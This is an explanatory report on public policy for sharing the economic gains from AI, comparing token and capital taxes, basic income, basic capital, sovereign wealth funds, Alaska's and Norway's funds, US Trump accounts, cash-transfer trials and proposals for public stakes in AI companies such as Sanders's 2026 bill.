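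Compute and robot taxes are taxes on equipment, so in the first stage Korinek and Lockwood would use them only if the government couldn't raise enough from taxing consumption. Under a robot tax, a company that replaced ten old machines with one efficient robot would pay more tax, even though it made the same thing with fewer resources. The argument for such taxes is stronger while people still compete with machines, because the taxes could steer companies towards technology that assists workers. That benefit mostly disappears once AI can replace nearly everyone. Growiec and colleagues discuss a variant in which the state sells a limited number of permits to build robots and compute. Companies would pay before they build, which makes the charge harder to evade.

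The token tax is the proposal aimed most directly at AI. Korinek and Lockwood would apply it only to final consumers, like a sales tax. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts wouldn't pay it, because a tax on business use would discourage efficient production. The token tax would therefore leave out most of Anthropic's present revenue, which comes from businesses. A general consumption tax would collect from those businesses indirectly, when their customers paid for the finished product.

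Growiec and colleagues find that a token tax, which is a tax on AI services, may reduce income inequality more in the short run than a tax on capital would, provided the government shares the proceeds equally, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. But in their model AI's share of national income eventually falls towards zero, so the token tax then raises very little relative to the economy. Revenue from a tax on computers and robots does not shrink in this way.

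The outcome depends partly on whether the tax is a percentage of what AI services earn, as in the model, or a fixed amount per token, as in many proposals. If the tax were $1 per million tokens and the price per million tokens fell from $10 to 50 cents, the tax would rise from 10% of the price to 200%. Revenue could keep growing with use, but the incentive to avoid the tax would grow too.

The model also separates AI software from the hardware that runs it, while real token prices cover both. If hardware became the scarce input, as Growiec and colleagues expect, it would make up more of each token's price, and a token tax would partly be a tax on hardware. This weakens their conclusion more than the difference between fixed and percentage charges does.

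Their forecast for AI's share of income is uncertain too. They leave market power out of the model, and a developer without serious competition could keep its prices high for a long time. They also point out that companies can manipulate the price of AI services more easily than the price of physical capital. For instance, a company could charge little for its model and a lot for the software that comes with it.

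The Cato Institute (2026) objects that any AI tax would raise too little. It cites a projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and says that taxing all of it would not cover the federal deficit. This is a good argument against expecting a token tax to replace taxes on wages. It applies less to broader taxes on capital or consumption, which would also reach the gains of companies that use AI but don't develop it. Cato adds that heavy taxes would push AI development abroad, though this depends on what other countries do.

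Growiec and colleagues rank a consumption tax below a capital tax, while Korinek and Lockwood prefer the consumption tax in the first stage. They judge the taxes by different effects. Growiec and colleagues look at how much each tax narrows the income gap and mostly take investment as given. Korinek and Lockwood count the growth that a country loses when people save less. The choice between the two taxes therefore depends on how much investment would fall.

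### Compensating the workers whom AI replaces

The taxes discussed so far would take money from owners or consumers. Jackson and Kanik ask whether a government could use taxes to leave every group of workers better off, including those whose wages fall because of AI. Their main tax model has two groups: replaceable workers, whose wages fall as AI gets cheaper, and builders, such as engineers, whose wages rise as it improves.

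The next table gives the model's results for an economy in which the groups are the same size and earn the same at the start, and only the builders produce AI. AI productivity is 1 when companies begin to use AI, and wages are totals for each group.

| AI productivity | Total output | Replaceable workers' wages | Builders' wages | Tax on builders that restores replaceable workers to 50 | Tax on builders that gives both groups equal incomes |
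|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 167 | 17 | 150 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 213 | 13 | 200 | 19% | 47% |

When AI productivity reaches 4, replaceable workers have lost 25 and builders have gained 50. A 25% tax on the builders covers the workers' whole loss and leaves the builders with 75, one and a half times what they started with. A slightly higher tax would leave both groups better off than before.

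The tax rate needed to prevent losses rises at first and then falls. Replaceable workers can't lose more than the 50 they began with, while builders' wages keep growing, so the government eventually needs a smaller fraction of those wages. The rate needed to keep incomes equal keeps rising because the wage gap keeps widening. Both rates are higher when there are more replaceable workers for each builder, so retraining workers as builders lowers the tax needed.

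If one company has a monopoly on AI, a tax on its profit can at first cover only part of the replaceable workers' losses. Under the same starting assumptions, it can cover all of them once AI productivity reaches about 5.9. A tax on builders alone is enough as long as AI productivity grows faster than the monopolist's markup, the ratio of its price to its costs. A 50% tax on the profit would not change the company's price, because the price that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. The company would therefore keep restricting supply. Capping the price at the competitive level would raise output, and with suitable transfers both groups could have more than under the monopoly.

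These results assume that everyone works the same amount whatever the tax rate, and that people who lose their jobs to AI find other work at lower pay. If builders worked less when their taxes rose, there would be less output to share. If replaceable workers became unemployed, the economy would also lose what they could have produced. A real government would also have trouble telling the groups apart, because the same programmer might be a builder one year and replaceable the next. It could tax high incomes and support low ones instead, but it would also tax surgeons and support people whose wages were low before AI.

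With competition, the model has no shareholders, and all income goes to workers. Jackson and Kanik suggest reading the tax on builders broadly, to include the owners of the chips, energy, land and data used to produce AI. Nvidia's shareholders would then help to pay it. However, the model assumes a fixed number of builders, while real investors can respond to a tax by funding fewer chip factories and data centres.

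## Cash payments, public services and shares for everyone

The main proposals for sharing the gains from AI differ in who owns the assets that produce the income.

| Scheme | Who owns the assets | What citizens receive | If the economy grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Private owners, who pay tax | Regular cash without conditions | A fixed payment falls behind; one tied to output or profits keeps up |
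| Universal basic services | Mostly private owners, who pay tax | Free services | Services improve if they become cheaper to provide or the government spends more |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Dividends or public services | The fund grows if it owns the assets that are gaining value |
| Universal basic capital | Individual citizens | Dividends, and sometimes votes | Citizens' wealth grows with the companies, but they get cash only if the companies pay it out |

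Trammell and Ho compare universal basic services to the Norwegian and Swedish welfare states, extended to cover all basic needs, including food and housing. Free housing would protect tenants from rent increases that could use up a cash payment, but it would give them less choice about where to live.

Universal basic capital could leave people short of cash even in a boom, because companies such as Anthropic may pay no dividends for years. Someone who couldn't sell the shares would get no income from them until the companies started paying dividends.

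### What equal payments would come to

US national income is roughly $27 trillion a year and the country has about 270 million adults, so splitting that income equally would give each adult about $100,000 a year before tax. The next table uses these round figures and assumes that prices and the number of adults stay the same.

| Part of national income shared equally | Yearly payment per adult now | After output doubles | If the payment stays at today's amount, its part of the doubled income |
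|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5,000 | $10,000 | 2.5% |
| 15% | $15,000 | $30,000 | 7.5% |
| 30% | $30,000 | $60,000 | 15% |

At today's output, the 15% payment would cost about $4 trillion a year, three-quarters of what the federal government collects. The 30% payment would cost about as much as all American taxes now raise, so taxes would have to double unless the payment replaced existing programmes.

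Most people's net gain would be smaller than the payment. If a flat 15% tax on all income paid for the $15,000, someone with an income of $60,000 would pay $9,000 in tax and gain $6,000 overall, and anyone with an income above $100,000 would pay more than they received.

Doubling output would not necessarily make up for lost wages. Suppose that labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10% as output doubles, so that average earnings per adult drop from $60,000 to $20,000. Even if only capital owners pay the tax, someone with average earnings and no assets is $10,000 worse off than before with the 15% payment. With the 30% payment she is $20,000 better off, and she breaks even at 20%.

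Growiec and colleagues warn that a payment fixed in dollars would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy. If it rose with inflation, it would still buy the same goods, but recipients would be outbid for things AI cannot make more of, such as homes in popular cities.

The economists therefore recommend tying a basic income to income from capital. Suppose capital's share of national income rises from 40% to 90% while output doubles. A basic income set at a quarter of all capital income would rise from $10,000 to $45,000 per adult, while one set at 10% of national income would rise from $10,000 to only $20,000. The payment tied to capital income would grow most when people lose their wages, and slowly if they kept most of their earnings.

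### Control over the companies

Trammell and Ho rank the schemes by how much control of capital they give citizens. Charity is lowest, because it depends on what owners choose to give. With a basic income, citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens themselves receive the dividends and perhaps hold the votes. The most extreme version would add "kill switches" for shutting down the machines that people own.

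The order is not strict. Trammell and Ho accept that a large democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of separate shareholders would have. Norges Bank Investment Management (2026), which runs Norway's fund, voted on 76,000 proposals at 7,000 shareholder meetings in half a year. Few people who owned a handful of shares would vote that often. But the fund's manager also complains that shareholders are losing voting rights and chances to hold boards accountable. At Anthropic, a public fund would also face the founders' built-in majority.

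Citizens who received cash could buy shares themselves, so a government that hands out assets needs a reason to make the choice for them. Trammell and Ho give three. The first is that many people might save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to being able to live on their earnings. The second is that if a few people controlled most of the capital, they could gain too much influence over everyone else, and someone deciding whether to sell a share has little reason to consider that. The third is economies of scale. A state fund could invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, and could manage everyone's money and shareholder votes more cheaply than individuals could separately.

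The case for cash is that people have different needs and usually know their own best. Someone who owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20% interest can use a $5,000 cash payment to clear the debt and save $1,000 a year. If the government instead gives her $5,000 of shares that return 7%, she gains only $350 a year. People who want security can use their cash to buy bonds, shares or, in Trammell and Ho's example, a family farm.

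None of the three reasons clearly favours giving everyone shares that they must keep. If people save too little, the government could invest their payments automatically and let them opt out. Economies of scale are mainly an argument for one large fund. The best argument for restricting sales is their effect on others, because ownership could become concentrated even if every seller made a sensible decision.

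### Why shares might narrow inequality more than cash

An equal payment by itself leaves the dollar gap between rich and poor unchanged. If one person has $20,000 and another has $80,000, giving each of them $10,000 leaves them $60,000 apart. Growiec and colleagues call a basic income neutral for inequality for this reason, and say its effect depends on who pays for it. "Neutral" is too strong, since the richer person goes from having four times as much as the poorer one to three times as much. If a 20% tax on both incomes funds the payment, the gap falls to $48,000. A tax on capital income would usually narrow it further.

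Universal basic capital is the only policy in the economists' survey that spreads ownership itself, and with it the income, and they rank it first. They rank a basic income close behind if it is funded by taxes on capital or by selling permits to build robots and computing hardware. In their model, taxes on consumption, land or energy reduce inequality less, and the effect of a token tax eventually disappears.

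In principle, a tax that took all the income from capital and paid it out equally as a basic income would leave everyone with as much as if they owned equal shares. The economists prefer shares because of how they expect owners to behave, though they call this part of their argument speculative. Owners who face a high tax every year have a reason to avoid it and to lobby for the basic income to grow more slowly than profits.

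However, the state first has to get the shares. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by M. B. Garman in which large companies would have to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, and the fund would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Giving up 2% of their shares would cost existing owners as much as a one-year wealth tax of 2%, so they would resist it for the same reasons. Garman suggests basing each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so that it could not avoid contributing by moving its headquarters abroad. The advantage of universal basic capital is that, after the transfer, the public keeps receiving income from the shares without the state having to collect another tax.

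### Whether people should be able to sell

Growiec and colleagues say that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their universal shares, because otherwise the scheme would stop reducing inequality. Suppose everyone receives $100,000 of shares that pay 5% a year. Someone who sells them and spends the money loses $5,000 a year for life to the buyer. If half the population did this, they would be back to having no income from shares, and in an economy with little paid work they might have no other income either. The government would probably then have to support them again.

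Selling shares does no harm to equality if the seller buys something else that earns as much. A complete ban would therefore block many harmless sales, such as those made to spread risk or buy a home. It would also treat people unequally in practice. A person with a terminal illness would get very little from an asset that pays 5% a year and that she can never sell.

Softer rules could prevent most of the damage. The state could hold the shares in a broad fund that sells a small slice each year and pays out the proceeds, so people would receive income even from companies that pay no dividends. People could be allowed to swap one investment for another but cash out no more than a few percent a year. If everyone received new shares annually, someone who made a bad decision would lose one year's allocation rather than a lifetime's income.

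A basic income may need similar limits. Trammell and Ho mention that governments might forbid people to borrow against their future payments, as the US already does with social security. A lifelong payment that nobody can sell or borrow against is similar to a share that nobody can sell. Growiec and colleagues are right that some limit is necessary if the aim is to keep incomes equal. But they deliberately take no position on how much inequality is acceptable, so their model can't show whether the limit is justified when some people would rather have the money now.

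### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2025 each recipient got $1,000, which cost $685.3 million, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The fund held $83 billion, about $121,000 per recipient, so the payments came to less than 1% of it. Most of the money Alaska takes from the fund goes to public services, and it pays for 50% to 60% of state operations.

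Alaska's dividend varies so much that residents cannot plan around it, even though the state owns the fund that pays it. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, according to the Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend*. In 2024 it was $1,702, including $298 of energy relief, according to *This year’s Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists $1,200 for 2026, which also includes some energy relief. The legislature decides the amount, and since 2020 it has approved larger dividends in election years.

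Alaska's dividend still matters to many families. Fortune (2025) describes a mother whose household expected three dividends, enough to cover a $2,600 bill with some left over. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022) that the dividend had not reduced total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Alaska therefore shows that a state can pay everyone for decades without people leaving work in large numbers. But nobody could live on $1,000 a year, so Alaska's experience is weak evidence about how a population would behave if it depended on such payments.

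Norway puts its oil fund's money into the general budget instead. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, or about $2.3 trillion, on 30 September 2026 (NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026)). That is roughly $400,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. The fund owns an average of 1.5% of every listed company in the world, and technology shares helped it to a record profit of $184 billion in the first half of 2026 (Fouche's *Norway wealth fund posts record $184 billion profit* (2026)). Norwegians are already sharing in the AI boom through better-funded services or lower taxes.

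The Norwegian government expects the fund to earn 3% a year after inflation and tries not to spend much more than that over time. It lowered the estimate from 4% in the budget for 2018, according to its *Fiscal policy in 2026*. *The Revised National Budget* (2026) puts planned spending for 2026 at 2.7% of the fund, or 12.6% of the normal output of the economy outside oil and gas. That 12.6% is the closest any large fund comes to the 15% in the worked example.

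It also makes the budget depend on share prices. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026) reports that 72.1% of the fund is in equities. If the fund lost a fifth of its value and the government kept withdrawing 2.7% of it each year, the government would have to cut spending by about 2.5% of output outside oil and gas, or raise taxes. The OECD warns that the fund pays for a growing share of public spending while the risk of a sudden fall in its value is increasing.

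A large country that starts without a fund would find it much harder to copy Norway. To pay every American adult $15,000 a year from a 3% return, the US would need about $135 trillion of assets, roughly 120 times the value of Anthropic's existing shares at its offer price. Norway also built its fund from oil revenue that went to the state from the start, and most working-age Norwegians have jobs and pay tax. The fund shows that a state can own a large amount of capital and spend the returns steadily, but not that it could do so after losing most of its revenue from taxes on work.

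### Investment accounts for American children

The nearest thing to universal basic capital in the US is the "Trump account", an investment account for children that Congress created in 2025. Citizens born from 2025 to 2028 can get $1,000 from the government. Families, employers and charities can add money, mostly within a limit of $5,000 a year. The accounts hold only funds that track US shares, and the child generally cannot withdraw anything until the year they turn 18, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *26 Million Trump Accounts and 8 Billion Dollars Later*.

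By October 2026, nearly 70 million children had a Trump Account (Tronco (2026), in *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*). The total balance passed $9 billion by the start of December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That is about $130 per child. Most of the early money came from a private donation by the computer maker Michael Dell and his wife Susan, who gave $6.25 billion of the roughly $8 billion in the accounts in mid-October.

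If the investments earn 7% a year, a single $1,000 deposit grows to about $3,400 by age 18. A child whose family also adds the full $5,000 every year has about $173,000, or 51 times as much. The accounts could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor children, even though everyone has the same kind of account. InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026) reported that participation was beginning to differ by income even before anyone could pay in.

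The government pays the $1,000 only after a parent claims the account. In the first week after the Treasury finished automatically opening more than 60 million accounts, parents claimed about 164,000, or 0.3% (Paudel 2026, *60 million children got Trump Accounts*). That was very early, but Britain had similar trouble with the Child Trust Funds it opened for children born between 2002 and early 2011. About 827,000 of the 3.8 million funds that have matured since 2020 are still unclaimed, with an average of £2,310 in each. Israel avoids part of the problem by investing a monthly sum for each eligible child even if the parents never choose a fund. Parents of about a third of the children born there in 2023 did not choose one.

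The American accounts test whether a government can give shares to almost everyone at low cost, but not whether people could live on the returns. At a 4% payout, a balance of $3,400 would provide $136 a year, and an income of $15,000 would take $375,000. The accounts also give children no real control over companies, because the fund manager votes on their behalf. Because the owners can withdraw the money as adults, the scheme does not meet Growiec and colleagues' condition.

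### Trials of regular cash payments

In the largest American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Sam Altman and OpenAI partly funded the trial. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and that their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so they were still far better off.

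A smaller German trial gave €1,200 a month for three years to just over 100 adults under 40 who lived alone. Bernhard, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found no sign that the recipients worked less, but such a small sample could easily miss a change as small as the American one.

The Kenyan trial run with the charity GiveDirectly is the largest, with about 23,000 recipients in 195 villages. Some villages received a lump sum, some received about $0.75 a day per adult for two years, and others received the same daily payment for twelve years. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found no overall fall in work after about two years, though people moved from paid jobs to running their own businesses. Because some recipients were promised payments for twelve years, this trial is the best evidence on how people respond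 to a lasting income. But many recipients were poor farmers who could use the cash to start a business, and people whose skills AI had replaced might not have that option.

Growiec and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature that trials generally find small effects on work and better wellbeing and security, and that no country has yet made a full basic income permanent. Of these results, the effect on work would matter least in an economy where AI does nearly everything, because people who stopped working would barely reduce output. But it matters a great deal during the transition, when taxes on wages still pay for most public spending.

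Outside donors or research budgets paid for these trials, so the trials cannot show how people would respond to the taxes needed for a national scheme. The American and German payments went to scattered individuals, too few to push up local rents. If every tenant in a city received $30,000 a year and the city built no new homes, landlords could take part of the money by raising rents. The payments to whole villages in Kenya give some evidence on local prices, but not on a national housing market. The participants also lived among people who still had jobs, so the trials reveal little about how a society would use its time if hardly anyone had a job.

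## Public stakes in AI companies and the companies' own pledges

Alaska and Norway built their funds from oil that the state already controlled, but a fund for AI would need shares that belong to someone else. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies suggested several ways to get them. As far as is publicly known, no developer had given the government any shares by early December.

| Proposal | How the public gets its shares | Who votes them | Who is paid | Latest known position |
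|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A tax of 50%, paid in new shares | A federal commission | Americans, in cash or services | In a Senate committee since June |
| Trump administration's talks | Mainly voluntary transfers | Undecided | Households, or children through their accounts | No decision in mid-June |
| OpenAI's reported offer | A gift of 5% | Undecided | American households | Very early talks in July |
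| OpenAI's policy paper | Left open | Left open | All citizens, perhaps in cash | A basis for discussion |
| Amodei's essay | No transfer; taxes pay for income support | Nobody | People who lose work, or everyone | A recommendation |

### A tax of half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. It would tax any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a scale that leading developers reached around 2023. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies that would owe the tax.

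Each company would pay in newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a case against the bill from the American Action Forum, a think tank, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would have to create 100 more and give those to the government, rather than transfer 50 of its existing shares, so an investor who held 10% of the company would then hold 5%.

Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days. Axios doubts that a large technology company could tell its AI operations apart from the rest of its business, and compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998. The bill also forbids a company in any other line of business from holding an AI company. Read literally, that could force Amazon and Google to give up their shares in Anthropic.

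A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The commission would also choose directors for each company's board. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency, even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

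The government would receive half of each class of shares, including the special classes that give Anthropic's founders and trust their control. With half of the votes, the commission could block a decision that needs a majority, but it would need some support from other shareholders to pass one. If the commission and the other shareholders disagreed, the company could reach deadlock.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. However, the bill does not guarantee anyone a payment. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and areas such as health care, education and housing. Congress would still have to pass a law to release the money and decide how to divide it.

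The fund might also lack the cash to make its payments. A 5% payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders own the other half of each company and would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion. That is more than two and a half times Nvidia's latest quarterly after-tax profit, annualized, and developers such as Anthropic may pay no dividends for years. Letting the fund sell a small portion of its shares each year would solve the problem, but the public's ownership would gradually shrink.

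The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate Finance Committee that same day. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

### What each stake is worth per person

The next table divides several possible stakes among about 342 million Americans. It uses a 4% payout, slightly lower than the bill's 5%.

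| Public stake | Value | Per person | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $2,050 | $82 |
| 5% of one company worth $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $220 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $43 billion | $125 | $5 |

Even the largest of these payments is smaller than Alaska's dividend in 2025. The payments would grow with the companies. If AI profits rose tenfold, a person might receive $8,200 a year from Sanders's fund, and the payment from a 5% stake in OpenAI would rise to about $50.

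### Stakes by agreement

President Trump endorsed a smaller public stake two weeks before Sanders introduced his bill. "It almost becomes a partnership with the American public", he told reporters (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials had held early talks with AI executives about acquiring shares, and that the government might pass the dividends on to Americans. Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025.

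Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them into Trump accounts, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund (Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*). The accounts are only for children, so a 45-year-old who lost her job to AI would get nothing directly, whereas a fund could pay her. Mueller also reports that executives at Microsoft and Meta had responded coolly to the idea, and that most of the industry apart from OpenAI disliked it.

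OpenAI's offer became public at the start of July. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company might give the government a 5% stake. It also cites a person familiar with the matter who called the talks very preliminary. OpenAI hoped that other developers would do the same. The shares could go into Trump accounts or another vehicle for households.

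OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in the ideas document it released with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). That fund would own a broader mix of assets, including shares in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, which makes sense if most of the gains go to AI's customers. But OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide where the money would come from, and calls all the document's ideas early and exploratory.

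In 2021 Altman made a more specific proposal, which Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Companies above a certain valuation would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. At that rate, existing owners would lose half of their company over about 27 years. For the companies in Sanders's estimate, the first year's transfer would be worth $350 billion, the same as the annual payout he has in mind, and the yearly transfer would grow with the companies. The slower pace would give investors time to adjust, but also time to get the law repealed.

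A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* cites Anthropic as a supporter of national funds with stakes in AI. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more cautious in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments will probably need to provide long-term income support. He suggests funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, and mentions universal capital accounts as another option. He does not propose that AI companies give up shares. His more immediate suggestions include tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and wage insurance, which would make up the difference for people who have to take lower-paid jobs.

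An article on LabourList (2026), a website about the Labour Party, argues for a British AI wealth fund. It warns that Britain could lose control of its data and the wealth made from it, and contrasts Norway's oil fund with what Britain did with its own North Sea oil. But Britain would find it harder than the US to acquire shares in the leading developers, because most of them are American. It would probably have to buy the shares or trade something the companies want for them, such as access to public data.

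### The Intel stake as a precedent

The US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9% of the company for about $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, according to Axios. That gave the government a paper gain of about $35 billion, or roughly $100 per American. Other chip stocks had also risen, so the gain is weak evidence about whether the government is a good owner. None of the gain went to households, because the deal included no plan for sharing it.

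Intel gave the government shares in return for grants. AI developers have no comparable grants, and buying the same percentage of a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost about $149 billion. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute makes a similar point about high valuations in Mueller's article. According to Axios, the government could use an existing law for the Intel deal, but a deal with AI developers would probably require an act of Congress.

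### Regulating a company you own

When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. A government that owned shares would lose money by delaying a release. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $85 billion, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4 billion, and one with a 50% stake about $43 billion.

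The government already has an interest in company profits, though, because it taxes them. Corporate tax nominally takes 21 cents of each dollar of profit. A 5% stake would add a claim on another 4 cents, and a 50% stake would add nearly 40. The objection is therefore much stronger against Sanders's fund than against OpenAI's offer, at least for regulation of the industry as a whole.

A stake in one company also gives the government a reason to favour that company over its rivals. David Sherman, who works for a cloud computing network, told Axios that OpenAI would get "a government stamp of approval". Owning the same percentage of every developer would remove that bias, but a common owner gains from higher prices across the industry, since a price war moves money from its companies to their customers. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from coordinating competing companies. The American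 Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban when the government's directors at every company have the same goals.

Supporters of public ownership could answer that the votes are worth the conflict of interest. Sanders says of AI that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down", and a commission that controlled half the votes could block a dangerous project without waiting for a new law. But slowing AI down could also reduce the payments that make the fund popular. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* also warns about concentrated power but differs sharply from Sanders on the remedy.

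### Buying protection

A company might offer shares in the hope of favourable treatment. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move". In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that both companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit.

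Such insurance could be cheap. If a company gives away 5% of its shares, the remaining owners come out ahead as long as the government's goodwill raises the company's value by more than about 5.3%. One large contract or avoided delay might raise it that much.

The pressure could also come from the government. Mueller suggests that the export controls imposed on Anthropic's models in June could become a step towards public stakes. A company that needs a licence cannot easily refuse if the people who grant it ask for shares.

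Fixed rules would leave less room for such deals than private negotiations do. Under Sanders's bill, every company above the threshold would owe the same 50% stake, so none could offer more in return for a favour. The bill also bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company. However, that rule applies only to the fund's money, so a future Congress that wanted to protect the public's $7 trillion could pay for a bailout with other money.

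### Who would pay for the shares

Axios objects that a tax paid in new shares would dilute the holdings of pension funds and 401(k) savers, the ordinary Americans whom Sanders wants to help. The Federal Reserve's figures on stock ownership give a rough idea of how much they would lose, assuming that American households bear the whole $7 trillion loss in proportion to the shares they own and that everyone has an equal interest in the fund.

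| Households, by wealth | Average loss on existing shares | Average household's interest in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | $2.6 million | $52,000 |
| Next 9% | $215,000 | $52,000 |
| Next 40% | $16,000 | $52,000 |
| Bottom half | $1,000 | $52,000 |

Counting retirement accounts might raise the loss for the next 40% to about $28,000, still well below $52,000. Most households would therefore gain on paper, so dilution is a weak objection to the transfer as a whole. The objection is stronger for some people, such as a retiree who lives alone and relies on savings invested heavily in technology shares. She would also exchange shares she can sell for an interest in a fund that she can't sell.

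The rule for later share issues could do more economic damage than the original transfer. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. Suppose a company is worth $100 after the first transfer, with the government and private owners each holding $50. New investors put in $10, raising the company's value to $110. The government keeps its half, now worth $55, and the new investors need shares worth $10 to break even, so the earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 to $45.

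Half of the money a company raised by issuing shares would in effect go to the government. In OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, existing private owners would have lost $61 billion this way. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to invest less. Paying staff in shares would become more expensive for the same reason. Congress could avoid most of this by exempting shares that investors buy at full price, but the government's 50% stake would then shrink each time a company raised money.

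The courts might also reject the tax. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but an ordinary tax does not count as a taking. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that officials could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying for it. Opponents could argue that a tax collected in shares is a taking for the same reason. Supporters could reply that the company creates new shares, so nobody hands over an existing one, and that Congress could have taxed the companies in cash.

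Another constitutional rule requires the government to divide a "direct" tax on property among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on AI companies. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax on AI activity. That label would probably help in court, but judges could still treat the transfer as a tax on property.

### When share prices fall

An index of American chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). If Sanders's fund fell that much and stayed there, the 5% payout would drop from about $1,020 per person to $770. The bill bases each payout on the fund's average value over one year, which would smooth out a bad month but not a long slump.

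Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses rather than the federal government. The government would indeed have paid nothing for its shares and would not have to cover the companies' debts. But a fund that owned half of each company would bear half of any loss in value, which would hurt people who had come to rely on its payments.

A fund of AI shares is risky, but its payments, like a basic income tied to capital income, would probably rise just as wages fell. It would therefore work a little like insurance against losing work to AI. It would be less useful in an ordinary recession, when jobs and share prices fall together. OpenAI's proposed mixed fund would lose less if only AI companies did badly, but it would also provide less of this insurance.

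A sovereign wealth fund usually invests a surplus, as Schena (2026) explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, but the US has a large deficit. According to Mueller, Trump's officials dropped an earlier plan for a national fund in 2025 because of concerns about government debt. A tax paid in shares would not require the government to borrow. But the government could sell the shares to repay some of its debt, so keeping them would amount to investing in AI with borrowed money.

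### What the public thinks

Diamant (2026) reported in July, in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, that nearly seven in ten Americans supported requiring AI firms to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. The figure comes from a survey of 1,690 adults by the polling company Verasight on 18 and 19 June. Verasight lists itself as the sponsor and gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

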